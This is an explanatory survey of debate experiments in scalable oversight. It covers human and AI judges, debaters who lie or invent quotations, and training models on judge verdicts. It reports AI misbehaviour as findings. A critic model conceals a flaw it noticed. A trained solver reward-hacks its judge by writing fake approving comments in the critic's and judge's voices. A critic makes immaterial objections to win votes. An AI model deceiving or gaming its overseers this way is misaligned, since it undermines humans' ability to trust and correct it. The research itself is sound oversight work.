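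Earlier experiments had given little reason to think that debate helped human judges. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired writers to read a short story and argue for one of two answers to a question about it. Judges then had 90 seconds to choose an answer. They always had the whole story, sometimes with passages the writers had picked out, and sometimes with both the passages and the arguments. The passages made judges more accurate, but the arguments had no clear effect. In a survey afterwards, a quarter of the judges said they didn't trust the arguments, but this made no visible difference to their accuracy.

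The writers had worked separately, so nobody had pointed out false statements in an opposing argument. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues therefore added a written reply to each argument. When judges read the arguments and replies, they were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and otherwise declined to answer. When they saw only the story and the passages, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%, a difference small enough to be chance.

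A debater can use a reply to expose a false claim or to make a false accusation. One published example concerns a story in which an alien ship has to deliver its passengers unharmed to its masters. A writer defending the wrong answer, that the masters were bounty hunters, called the correct argument deceptive, although the story never mentions bounty hunters. The debate ended there, so the writer of the correct argument couldn't answer the charge.

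### The New York University debates

Michael and colleagues changed the set-up so that judges had to depend on the debaters. They took questions from the same collection and kept only the hard ones, which most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. The judges never saw the stories, and general knowledge was little help because the stories were old science fiction.

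The researchers assigned one debater the correct answer and the other an incorrect one. Both wrote their opening statements at the same time and then took turns. Each turn could be up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The software highlighted genuine quotations, so the judge knew they were word for word. After each round, the judge could question the debaters, gave a probability for each answer, and decided whether to continue the debate. Nineteen people took part as debaters and judges, twelve of them undergraduates from the university's debate team.

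The scoring rewarded judges for reporting what they really believed:

> judge's score = log₂(probability given to the correct answer) − 0.05 × (times the judge continued the debate)

Apart from the small penalty for length, a judge who assigns 90% probability to the correct answer loses 0.15 points, one who assigns it 50% loses 1 point, and one who assigns it 1% loses 6.6. As with the squared penalty in the travellers' reviews example, judges who exaggerate their confidence can expect to lose more points.

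A debater's score was the same logarithm, applied to the probability the judge gave that debater's answer. Because judging was belief-based, an exposed falsehood lowered a debater's score only to the extent that it lowered the judge's confidence in that debater's answer.

The team collected 413 sessions. Some were consultancies, in which a single expert argued for an assigned answer that had a 50% chance of being wrong. In others, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human experts.

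| Setting | Sessions | Judge was right |
|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84% |
| Human consultancy | 96 | 74% |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78% |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80% |

The ten-point gap between human debate and human consultancy was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04). The team also began running consultancies months after the debates, with a somewhat different group of people. The gap remained barely significant after they adjusted for differences between judges.

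One question shows how an opponent can help. In "The Cool War", the Russian spy Pashkov sells ammunition to two Cubans, and the judge has to say why. The correct answer is that he wants scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong one is that he wants the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. A consultant with no opponent defended the wrong answer by returning repeatedly to a genuine line in which Pashkov says his side favours any disturbance close to the United States. The judge ended up 60% sure of the wrong answer.

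In the debate on the same question, the debater arguing for the correct answer quoted a later passage in which Pashkov leaves the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car. The judge ended up 99% sure of the right answer. The judge only needed to see this passage, which the consultant had never quoted, and nobody had to catch a lie.

### What judges did about lies

Irving and colleagues wanted judges to punish a debater if the opponent showed that they had made a misleading statement. Michael and colleagues dropped that rule because even a skilled debater on the correct side might misread the story, and judges couldn't always tell whether someone had lied. The team also wanted to see what norms would develop without a rule. They told judges only to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct.

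The judges nevertheless developed something close to the abandoned rule. When they caught a debater in an obvious lie, they typically ruled strongly against that debater. Michael and colleagues report this as a general observation and don't say how often it happened. The judges did not develop this norm in isolation, since many participants came from competitive debating, and later in the study the group met regularly to discuss debates that had gone wrong.

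Ruling against a liar may have been good judgement if wrong-side debaters told obvious lies much more often than correct-side ones. Michael and colleagues expect this norm to become more useful as debaters improve, which fits the earlier calculation for skilled debaters. They also say it sometimes led judges to the wrong verdict. In some debates, the wrong-side debater persuaded the judge that an honest opponent had lied.

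### A misreading and a deliberate lie

In "Jupiter's Joke", a convict called Casey Ritter takes a deal to go to Jupiter and trade a hoard of emeralds for a secret technology held by the planet's scorpion-like inhabitants. The question was what the title meant. The correct answer was that the joke was sending Ritter to face creatures that weren't as deadly as people thought. The wrong answer was that the creatures were tricking him and planned to steal the emeralds and hold him for ransom.

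The debater on the correct side argued that the emeralds were already on Jupiter and didn't belong to Ritter anyway. The opponent quoted a passage saying a patrol had picked them up on Mars, and explained that Ritter was taking them to Jupiter. The first debater admitted reading the story too quickly, but pointed out that there was no evidence of a ransom plan. The opponent had already conceded that the story contained no direct evidence of one.

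After this exchange, the judge's probability for the correct answer rose from 35% to 50%. The judge then asked the correct-side debater to explain the "lie". The debater admitted the mistake again, and the probability fell to 10%. The judge wrote that this was the second time the debater had told a "flat-out lie" and that this alone was reason enough to vote the other way. The judge also thought that neither side had shown what the joke was and that the wrong answer was the more reasonable explanation of the story.

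Correcting the misreading removed an objection to the wrong answer, because the creatures could hardly have stolen the emeralds from Ritter on his arrival if the emeralds had already been on Jupiter. But the correction provided no evidence that the creatures planned to steal anything. A judge who treated the misreading as an honest mistake would have had much less reason to distrust the debater's other claims.

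In a debate about the story "Stalemate in Space", the debater on the correct side lied on purpose. In the story, Evelyn is undercover and has to deceive Perat, an enemy officer who can read minds. The correct answer was that Perat trusted her because she had fooled him, and the wrong answer was that he manipulated her by reading her true thoughts. The debater on the correct side first quoted a passage in which Perat accepts the false memories Evelyn has supplied.

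The opponent then claimed that Perat had manipulated Evelyn into shooting her own father. The correct-side debater could have argued that Evelyn shot him to protect her cover. Instead, the debater said another woman had fired the shot while Evelyn watched. The opponent replied with passages suggesting that only Evelyn and Perat were on the balcony. The judge had earlier given the correct answer a 75% probability but ended at 1%, reasoning that nothing showed another woman had been there. Michael and colleagues say the debater lost because of the lie.

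The quotation about the false memories was still in the transcript, highlighted in yellow, so the judge could believe it without trusting the debater who had chosen it. The debater had good evidence and lied anyway. A judge who took the lie as a sign that the debater had nothing better would have been mistaken.

The team picked the "Stalemate in Space" debate because it was unusual. "Jupiter's Joke" was one of five human debates they published as a random sample.

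### What went wrong in the other debates

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human debate that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes, often giving a debate more than one label. They published percentages, which fit a total of 24 debates. The approximate counts for the main causes are:

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Share of wrong debates | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-side debater failed to use important evidence | 46% | 11 |
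| Judge missed a clear argument from the correct side | 38% | 9 |
| Wrong-side debater played on the judge's false intuition | 29% | 7 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25% | 6 |
| Debaters didn't respond to each other | 21% | 5 |
| Judge misread the question | 17% | 4 |
| Opponent exposed a falsehood by the correct-side debater | 8% | 2 |
| Judge changed sides and stopped at once | 8% | 2 |

The two debates with an exposed falsehood may well be the ones about Ritter and Evelyn. Correct-side debaters hurt their own cases far more by leaving out evidence. Judges' accuracy would have risen from 84% to 86% if they had reached the right verdict in those two debates, or to about 92% if they had done so in the 11 debates with badly used evidence. That is close to the 92.5% ceiling the team estimated from flaws in the questions.

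Several of the judges' errors also made it harder for debaters to expose lies. When a judge stops after the opening statements, neither side can refute anything. When a judge changes sides and stops immediately, the other debater cannot reply to the argument that changed the verdict. Michael and colleagues suggest making judges wait at least one more round in both cases.

The count of two does not show that a catch is strong evidence against a debater's answer. The likelihood ratio depends on how often opponents caught each side in all 154 debates, and the error table covers only the 24 wrong verdicts. It omits any debate in which the judge learned of a falsehood by the correct side and still ruled correctly. It also has no entry for wrong-side debaters caught in falsehoods, and most debates with such a catch probably ended in correct verdicts, which the table excludes.

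Suppose, for illustration, that opponents caught wrong-side debaters in 30 of the 154 debates. The published count would be compatible with any of these possibilities:

| Correct-side debaters caught | Of these, still won | Likelihood ratio | Chance that a caught debater is wrong, from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 15 | 94% |
| 10 | 8 | 3 | 75% |
| 30 | 28 | 1 | 50% |

At least one published debate looks like a case that the table would omit. The question was about the specialties of two doctors, one in red and one in green. The answer marked correct was "unknown", and the wrong answer was "blood and brain". The debater defending "unknown" said that the doctors had no specialties and shared the work. The opponent accused this debater of lying and quoted the story to show that one doctor practised medicine and the other surgery.

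The judge still ruled for "unknown", giving it a probability of 60%, because there was so little evidence for blood and brain. But neither answer was right, because the question's author had made a mistake. The quotation disproved what the debater had said about the doctors, but it was equally strong evidence against the opponent's own answer.

The team has released the debates, so another researcher could count how often each side caught the other saying something false. They would also have to separate lies from mistakes and decide how to treat false accusations.

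### GPT-4 as a bad liar

Oddly, judges in the GPT-4 consultancies were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. With human consultants, judges did worse when the consultant argued for the wrong answer, and were fooled 40% of the time.

Michael and colleagues suggest that when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, a judge might expose it by catching it in a badly executed lie or getting it to make a convincing case for the right answer. When it argued for the right answer, nothing similar happened to settle the judge's doubts, so some judges continued to distrust it.

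If this explanation is right, exposed falsehoods were useful evidence here because the model lied badly and mostly when it had to defend the wrong answer. Michael and colleagues think GPT-4 may have argued poorly for false answers partly because its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest. Participants learned to ask it about the answer it wasn't defending, because it would often reveal which one was correct. They also became suspicious when it quoted very little or when its quotations didn't match its claims. These signs could reveal that a consultant was defending the wrong answer even if every statement it made was true.

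The judges' suspicion also led to mistakes, as they rejected 26% of the correct answers GPT-4 defended. So if GPT-4 argued for the correct and incorrect answers equally often, judges would be right only about 77% of the time when they rejected its answer, and about 85% of the time when they accepted it.

The gap between 87% and 74% could also be chance, since it amounts to roughly five verdicts among 76 consultancies, about 38 of each kind. The result dates from 2023, and developers have long since surpassed the model tested. A judge who relied on it now would be assuming that newer models are just as bad at lying.

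### Stronger AI debaters

A few months later, a stronger model was already better at lying. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4-Turbo, which wrote 16 versions of each argument and selected the one it rated most persuasive. The questions came from the same collection as before. The 21 human judges gave 953 verdicts and were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% after a consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

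This time, consultants arguing for the wrong answer did mislead judges. They quoted real passages that seemed to support their case and left out those that would have disproved it. Khan and colleagues found that in 74% of the wrong consultancy verdicts, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of the consultant. These judges had no exposed lie to judge by, and when no contrary evidence appeared, they couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding it or none existed.

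Khan and colleagues also read the transcript of every debate that ended in a wrong verdict (about 57, judging by their percentages). In 67% of these, or about 38, the debater arguing for the correct answer chose poor quotations. Often this debater didn't use a line from the story that proved the correct answer or disproved something the opponent had said. In 26%, the debater arguing for the correct answer didn't respond adequately to the opponent's arguments.

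A debater on the wrong side could state a falsehood and not be caught, because the correct-side debater missed the line that refuted it. Such misses lower the rate at which opponents catch wrong-side debaters, which lowers the likelihood ratio of a catch. A debater who is never caught may also just have had a careless opponent.

Khan and colleagues had no category for debaters who argued the correct side and were caught in a falsehood. Being caught may never have led to a wrong verdict, or they may have put such cases under another heading. Their table, like the New York University one, leaves out every debate that the judge got right.

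Their judges seem to have relied more on evidence than on the debaters' honesty. Of the 16 who answered a survey during the trial experiments, 81% said they mostly used the quotations to decide. Software checked each quotation against the story and marked it as verified or unverified, so a judge could spot an invented one without help from the opponent. The researchers also let some judges question the debaters between rounds, but this made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

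In a separate test by Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo judged least accurately when debaters could argue but not quote, and most accurately when they could only quote. The researchers attribute this to wrong-side debaters being able to lie more easily without quotations. AI judges may not respond to debates as people do. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* examined this difference in 2026. But a human judge would face the same problem. If debaters can't show any verified evidence, one of them can invent a different story to fit the wrong answer, and a judge who hasn't read the real story can't tell that it was invented.

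More skilled debaters also seemed to help human judges. When Khan and colleagues replaced GPT-4-Turbo with two weaker models, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, judges were less accurate. The weaker models also invented more quotations, so judges would have had more falsehoods to catch. But the researchers didn't publish separate figures for invented quotations used to defend right answers and those used to defend wrong ones. Without those figures, a judge who spots an invented quotation knows to ignore it but can't tell how far to lower the probability of the answer it was meant to support.

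## Experiments with AI judges

Debaters sometimes falsely accuse each other of saying something untrue, so it matters whether an AI judge checks an accusation or just accepts it. Early results with AI judges were mixed. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found in 2024 that weak judges did better with debate than with consultancy when the consultant's side was assigned at random. But when judges could already see all the relevant material, debate didn't consistently beat letting them answer on their own.

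Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined that situation more closely in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* and had transcripts reviewed to see how the judges handled criticism.

### A critic that may agree

In this version of debate, one model, the proposer, answers a question. A second copy of the model, the critic, says whether it agrees. Both then make two speeches, and neither may change its position. A weaker model judges the answer and the critic's position separately, so both debaters can win or both can lose. In the holiday debate, Alice would propose Alaska and Bob would say whether he agreed, without having to argue for Bali.

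The comparison condition was a consultancy in which the proposer defended its own answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model must infer a rule from pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid. Hidden tests determined whether each program was correct, and a hidden grid determined whether each puzzle answer was. The judge saw the problem and the full answer, so it lacked only the ability to tell whether the answer was correct.

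Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1. F1 measures how well a judge applies one label, such as "correct":

> F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

In the F1 for "correct", a hit is a right answer that the judge accepts, a false alarm is a wrong answer it accepts, and a miss is a right answer it rejects. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". If 75 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts all 100, its accuracy is 75%, but its macro-F1 is 43%, because its F1 is 86% for "correct" and 0% for "incorrect".

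| Debaters | Judge | Task | Macro-F1, debate minus consultancy | p-value | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points | < 0.001 | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | < 0.001 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 0.003 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 0.23 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
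| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 0.93 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

Debate helped in three pairings, mainly because judges endorsed fewer wrong answers. These endorsements fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, and judges rejected no more right answers than before. In the other two pairings, the experiment would probably have missed a gain smaller than 3 to 5 points.

The gain also depended on the judge's instructions. The main prompt included instructions to distrust the proposer's defence of its own work and to trace an example independently. With a simpler prompt, the larger Qwen pairing gained 7.3 points from debate instead of 14.0, because the judge did about as well in debates but much better in consultancies. With the main prompt and the 122B model as judge, the gain shrank to 3.3 points, again because the judge needed less help.

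### How much an objection was worth

We can calculate a likelihood ratio for an objection from the critics' published error rates. An objection is an accusation the judge hasn't yet checked, but the calculation is the same as for an exposed falsehood. The figures below are approximate.

| Critic | Objects to wrong answers | Objects to right answers | Likelihood ratio | Critic's error rate | Judge's error rate with only the answer |
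|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 73% | 5% | 15 | 11% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78% | 1% | 60 | 9% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49% | 3% | 18 | 22% | 37% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 47% | 4% | 10 | 20% | 17% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 63% | 16% | 4 | 24% | 25% |

The ratio for Gemini is especially uncertain because its critic objected to only one right answer. About a third of the weakest critic's objections were to right answers.

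The critic, gpt-oss-120B, was ten times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one, yet debate didn't help its judge. The judge working alone made fewer errors than the critic, so it had probably already noticed many of the same flaws. A judge should change its assessment in response to an objection only to the extent that the objection adds to what the judge can already see in the answer.

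Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for debate to help. The first is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also considered a simpler explanation, that models are better at checking answers than at producing them. That was true in all five pairings, so it can't explain why debate helped in only three.

A critic's agreement was less informative than an objection. When the Opus critic agreed with an answer, the answer was still wrong about a quarter of the time, so a judge who assumed that unchallenged answers had no serious flaws would have made many mistakes.

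### Did the judges check?

The other condition is that the judge treats criticism as a claim to verify, not as testimony to summarise. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review transcripts and record whether the judge had done its own checking, for instance by tracing the program or building a test case.

In full debates, the judges in the three successful pairings did their own checking in at least 91% of their correct verdicts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of its correct consultancy verdicts but only 31% of its correct debate verdicts. For Qwen3-4B, the rate fell from 67% to 53%. Adding a critic seems to have led these two judges to repeat the critic's points instead of checking for themselves.

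No human checked the reviewer's labels, and one of the judges was itself a Claude Opus model. The exact rates are therefore uncertain, but the drop for gpt-oss is too large to be explained by the small number of transcripts.

The scores alone can't show that checking helped. In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 in debates was within 3 points of the critic's. The Qwen judge, for example, was wrong in 12% of debates and its critic in 11%. A judge that copied the critic would therefore have done about as well. Checking may have told the judge that the critic was worth following, or it may have made little difference. A better test would use a critic that often makes false accusations, as a critic trained to win might. Checking should lead the judge to reject those accusations, which a judge that copied the critic would accept.

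Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference to accuracy. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without them in 94% to 99% of cases, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening review. Rebuttals did change the verdicts of the weakest judge, Qwen3-4B, turning 104 rejections into endorsements and 28 endorsements into rejections, but its error rate hardly changed. These results come from models that had already finished training, so rebuttals might still be useful as training material.

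Elasky and colleagues describe their account as a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so it is impossible to tell which condition mattered. The successful pairings also used the most capable models, and only those models attempted the logic puzzles.

### A false accusation against a wrong program

In one debate, the judge, gpt-oss-20B, did check an accusation. The programming problem is to find the smallest number of grid points to block so that nobody can step from a point within distance n of the centre to a point farther away. The proposer's program prints 1 if n is 0. Otherwise it prints four times the smallest power of two that is at least n.

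The program gives the right answers for the three examples in the problem, where n is 1, 2 and 3. It fails at n = 4, where it prints 16 although 20 points are needed, so the critic was right to disagree. But the critic misquoted the program as printing 4 × n. That formula would give 12 for n = 3, where the right answer is 16, and 0 for n = 0, where the right answer is 1.

The judge compared this accusation with the code, saw that it was false, and ruled with 99% confidence that the program was correct. It had checked what the program did but not whether the formula solved the problem. In its table of tests, the judge used that same formula to calculate the expected answer for n = 10. The critic had accepted the formula too, so nobody had challenged the real error.

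Catching the critic's false claim removed the only objection raised against the program, but it gave the judge little reason to trust the program more than before the critic spoke.

In their summary of this debate, Elasky and colleagues say that the program has no special case for n = 0 and that the judge invented one, but the full transcript they published shows the special case. The debate is therefore poor evidence that the judge ignored sound criticism, but it clearly shows a correct critic losing because of a false statement.

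### Judges that can check only a few claims

Checking can mislead a judge that can verify only a few claims. Suppose the judge of the holiday debate may ask two yes-or-no questions of a fact-checker who has read the travel records. Alice has said that an Alaskan airline refunded its passengers without complaint. The records confirm the refunds but don't mention complaints, so the fact-checker answers no when the judge asks whether her statement is true. The judge may then treat the whole statement as false, even though the part that mattered was true.

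The judge could also ask the fact-checker about Bob's claim that Bali has an international airport. The fact-checker would confirm it, and the judge would trust the rest of Bob's case more, even though Alice never disputed the claim.

Even a small error rate in the fact-checker matters when one side rarely says anything false. Suppose that 20% of wrong-side statements and 2% of correct-side statements are false. If the fact-checker is always right, a "no" is 10 times as likely for a wrong-side statement as for a correct-side one. If it misjudges 5% of true statements and 5% of false ones, it returns "no" for 23% of wrong-side statements and 6.8% of correct-side ones, and the ratio drops to 3.4. After a "no", a judge who started at even odds should then be 77% sure that the debater is on the wrong side, instead of 91%.

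The judge can reduce both problems by checking claims that the answer depends on and by letting the fact-checker reply that the records don't contain the relevant information.

### People and models judging the same kind of debate

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* compares human and AI judges on ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about. For each topic, the researchers wrote ten pairs of one true and one false statement. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated each pair, one arguing for the true statement and the other for the false one. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words.

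Judges chose a statement and gave their confidence before and after the debate, which let the researchers separate what judges learned from what they already believed. The researchers also arranged for about half of the human judges to start with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one. For example, a judge might believe that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed, which would make a false statement about American aviation policy sound plausible.

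People's accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In consultancies it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be chance. The people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so they had more room to improve, and they were still wrong more than 40% of the time afterwards.

The results for AI judges to whom the researchers had given no particular belief were mixed:

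| Judge | Before the debate | After the debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 improved, while Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, though its decline could be due to chance. The small open model Gemma-3-4B ended slightly below the accuracy of random guessing. The contrast with people is less direct than the title suggests, because most of these models already knew the answer to more than 80% of the questions, so debate had few errors to correct and could change many right answers to wrong ones.

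The researchers also instructed AI judges to hold correct or false beliefs. When the belief was false, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 13% to 8% and GPT-5.2's from 17% to 6%, but raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 4% to 20%. Two of the judges became more committed to the false belief after reading a debate that included the case against it. They may only have been following their instructions, so it isn't clear that a model with a sincere false belief would do the same.

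Another part of the study bears more directly on whether judges check what they hear. Panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate and then discussed it. When the panel didn't have to agree, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, while judges in the majority did so 8% of the time. Minority judges who were right changed their answers more often than those who were wrong (26% against 18%).

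The pattern reversed on panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models. Only 11% of correct minority judges switched to the wrong answer, while 28% of mistaken minority judges switched to the right one. Identical judges may be too ready to accept an opinion because several copies of themselves share it. That possibility is a reason not to count their verdicts as independent evidence.

### Arguing for the wrong side without lying

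None of these accuracy figures shows how often a debater lied, since a debater assigned the wrong side may believe what it argues.

Carro and colleagues therefore measured what debaters believed before they argued. They asked four models 300 moral and other subjective questions, five times each, and then reworded the questions. They dropped every question on which rewording changed any model's answer, which left 145. The models debated these before a weaker judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, sometimes defending the position they had favoured and sometimes the opposite one.

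Models were more persuasive when they argued for what they believed. But when another model compared pairs of arguments, it gave higher ratings to those that went against the debater's belief, particularly for clarity and relevance. A judge therefore can't assume that a well-made argument is sincere. Since the questions had no agreed answers, the experiment also can't show whether sincere debaters are more often right.

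When the models could choose a side, they tended to pick the one the judge seemed likely to favor based on its description, even when that side conflicted with their earlier answers. Letting debaters choose a side therefore doesn't guarantee that they believe it.

In one of the programming debates that Elasky and colleagues published, the critic came much closer to lying. The problem was to build a tree of n points with a given total, where the total is found by counting each point together with everything below it and adding up the counts. The critic had agreed that the proposer's program was correct. Its speech then included some of its private reasoning, in which it worked out that the total can never be less than 2n − 1 and noticed that the program might accept smaller totals. It considered admitting this, recalled an instruction not to change its position, and then told the judge that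 the program was correct.

The judge tested the program with three points and a requested total of 3. The program should have reported that no such tree exists, but it returned one with a total of 5. The judge ruled that the program was wrong and that the critic had been wrong to endorse it. The failed test was enough for both rulings, whether or not the critic had lied.

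## What happens when models are trained on debate verdicts

In the experiments with AI judges, the verdicts did not affect how the debaters argued later. When developers use verdicts as rewards, a debater learns to do whatever wins, and a critic may learn that trivial or invented objections win as often as sound ones. A critic that raises such objections would make the judge less reliable, but it might still push the other debater towards better answers, as long as correct answers keep earning higher rewards than wrong ones.

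In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on reading questions from the same collection as the New York University debates. Their main finding was that judges became more accurate. As Kenton and colleagues describe the design, each debater had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. This kind of training teaches a model to defend an answer but not to choose one, because the researchers assign it.

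### Alice solves, Bob objects

Kenton and colleagues wanted a model that gives better answers, so in their 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind they let Alice choose hers.

1. Alice gets a competition-style mathematics problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. Bob reads the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice wins.
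4. Alice's reward is her share of the votes, and Bob's is the rest. If she gets six of the eight, her reward is 0.75 and his is 0.25.

Alice and Bob are the same model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different prompts. The judge is Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which the researchers never updated. It could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

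The researchers ran two comparisons. In one, the judge read Alice's solution without a critique. In the other, they replaced the judge with an answer checker that rewarded Alice for matching the correct answer. Outside the second comparison, they used the correct answers only to measure progress.

The designers keep only Alice's first answer after training, as in the original proposal, so Kenton and colleagues accept that Bob may lie. They compare him to a highly motivated defence lawyer, whose job is to attack the solution as hard as possible whether or not it is right.

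### Judging the final answer

As in belief-based judging, the judge rules for Alice if her final answer seems correct, even if her reasoning is flawed. Otherwise, the judge rules for Bob.

This rule can give the judge more work. If Bob exposes a false step, the answer may still be right, and the judge may have to solve the problem from scratch to find out. Under the lose-if-caught rule, the judge could stop as soon as it had confirmed the error. Kenton and colleagues say solving the problem is much harder than confirming a single error, and that this reduces the advantage debate has in theory.

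In one published transcript, the judge chose a winner without fully solving the problem. Alice had to find the smallest possible value of an expression. She assumed a certain sum could be as low as about 3.62 and got an answer of about 15.86. Bob objected that no numbers allowed by the problem make the sum that low. The judge confirmed this, tried several ways to find the true minimum (about 15.97), failed, and still ruled for Bob. Alice's error mattered because the expression can't take the value she gave.

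The judge's prompt contains one exception to the final-answer rule. If Alice cites an advanced result, such as a theorem or a competition solution, without proving it, the judge must treat her solution as incorrect. The prompt includes a warning that she might cite results that don't exist. Like the lose-if-caught rule, this exception can make Alice lose with a correct answer, but here Bob doesn't have to show that anything she said was false. The exception also applied when there was no critic, so the experiment can't show its effect.

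### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

| How the researchers rewarded Alice | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge's votes, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge's votes after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Matching the correct answer | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last rows. The two-point gain is modest, and the evidence for it is weaker than the published statistics suggest. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They did three training runs without a critic, four with a critic, and one with the correct answers.

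They think what happened after the peak is more important. Without Bob, Alice's accuracy fell while her reward kept rising, because she was learning to exploit the judge's errors. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off. Developers who don't have the correct answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that doesn't make the model worse if they train it for too long.

In the runs without Bob, Alice learned to impersonate the other participants. In one late solution, she had to find in how many orders a secretary could type the letters left after lunch. She answered 128, but the correct answer is 704. She had overlooked that the last letter might already have been typed or might arrive partway through the afternoon. She then added comments in the voices of Bob and the judge, saying that Bob couldn't find any flaws and that her logic was good. The real judge ruled for her.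 By 30% of the way through training, she was impersonating other participants in about 90% of her solutions.

To measure how reliable the judge was, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

> MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts and FN the correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge has an MCC of 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth has an MCC of 0. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are correct, and a judge accepts 72 of those and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. Its accuracy is 77%, but its MCC is only 0.26 because it rejects only 5 of the 25 wrong answers.

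The judge's MCC fell steadily without Bob and stayed stable for much longer with him. But the debate runs also used a quarter of the learning rate, and only about half of each training batch went to improving Alice's solutions. Slower learning may also have delayed the reward hacking, so Bob's critiques may not explain the whole difference.

### Telling Bob to raise only material flaws

Kenton and colleagues tried two prompts for Bob. The "Honest Broker" prompt tells him to look for one error that changes the final answer and to ignore minor issues. If he finds no such error, he should confirm that Alice is right. The "Incentive-Aligned" prompt tells him to give the strongest evidence against her. If he finds no error, he should tell the judge which part to examine most carefully rather than say that she is right.

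After training, Bob behaved the same way under both prompts. He often conceded early in training, but by late training he rarely did, and he nitpicked under either prompt. The researchers published no separate accuracy figure for the Incentive-Aligned prompt. They used it in only one run and combined the results with those of other runs, so the evidence that the prompts made no difference comes from reading the transcripts.

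Bob ignored the instruction because his reward is his share of the votes. Suppose Alice is right and would get all eight votes if Bob confirmed it. Bob then gets nothing by confirming it. If he instead makes an immaterial objection, such as that the problem doesn't say whether the numbers are real or complex, and one vote changes, he gets 0.125 even though he loses the debate. Objections like this occasionally won him some votes, though rarely a majority.

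Bob's other main strategy was to point out steps Alice had skipped or hadn't justified. The judge found these objections convincing, although a skipped step doesn't make the final answer wrong. Alice kept taking shortcuts anyway.

Bob also kept using the prompt's language about material errors when he hadn't found one. In the debate about the minimum, he announced a "single, outcome-changing error" and was right. In another debate, about geometric sequences (where each term is the previous one multiplied by a fixed number), he used the same phrase to attack how Alice had handled the case where the first term is zero. Her solution was correct, including that case, and the judge checked it and ruled for her.

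### Why Bob needed a word limit

These results depend on limiting Bob's critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew much longer and he won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues report that Alice's accuracy then collapsed. If Bob wins no matter what Alice writes, she gets no more reward for a correct answer than for a wrong one.

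Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he writes, while she has to prepare for every possible attack. Even when limited to 150 words, he used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the debates, though Alice's accuracy stayed stable. Kenton and colleagues think that with current models and protocols, debate training will produce debaters that exploit the judge unless the designers restrict them.

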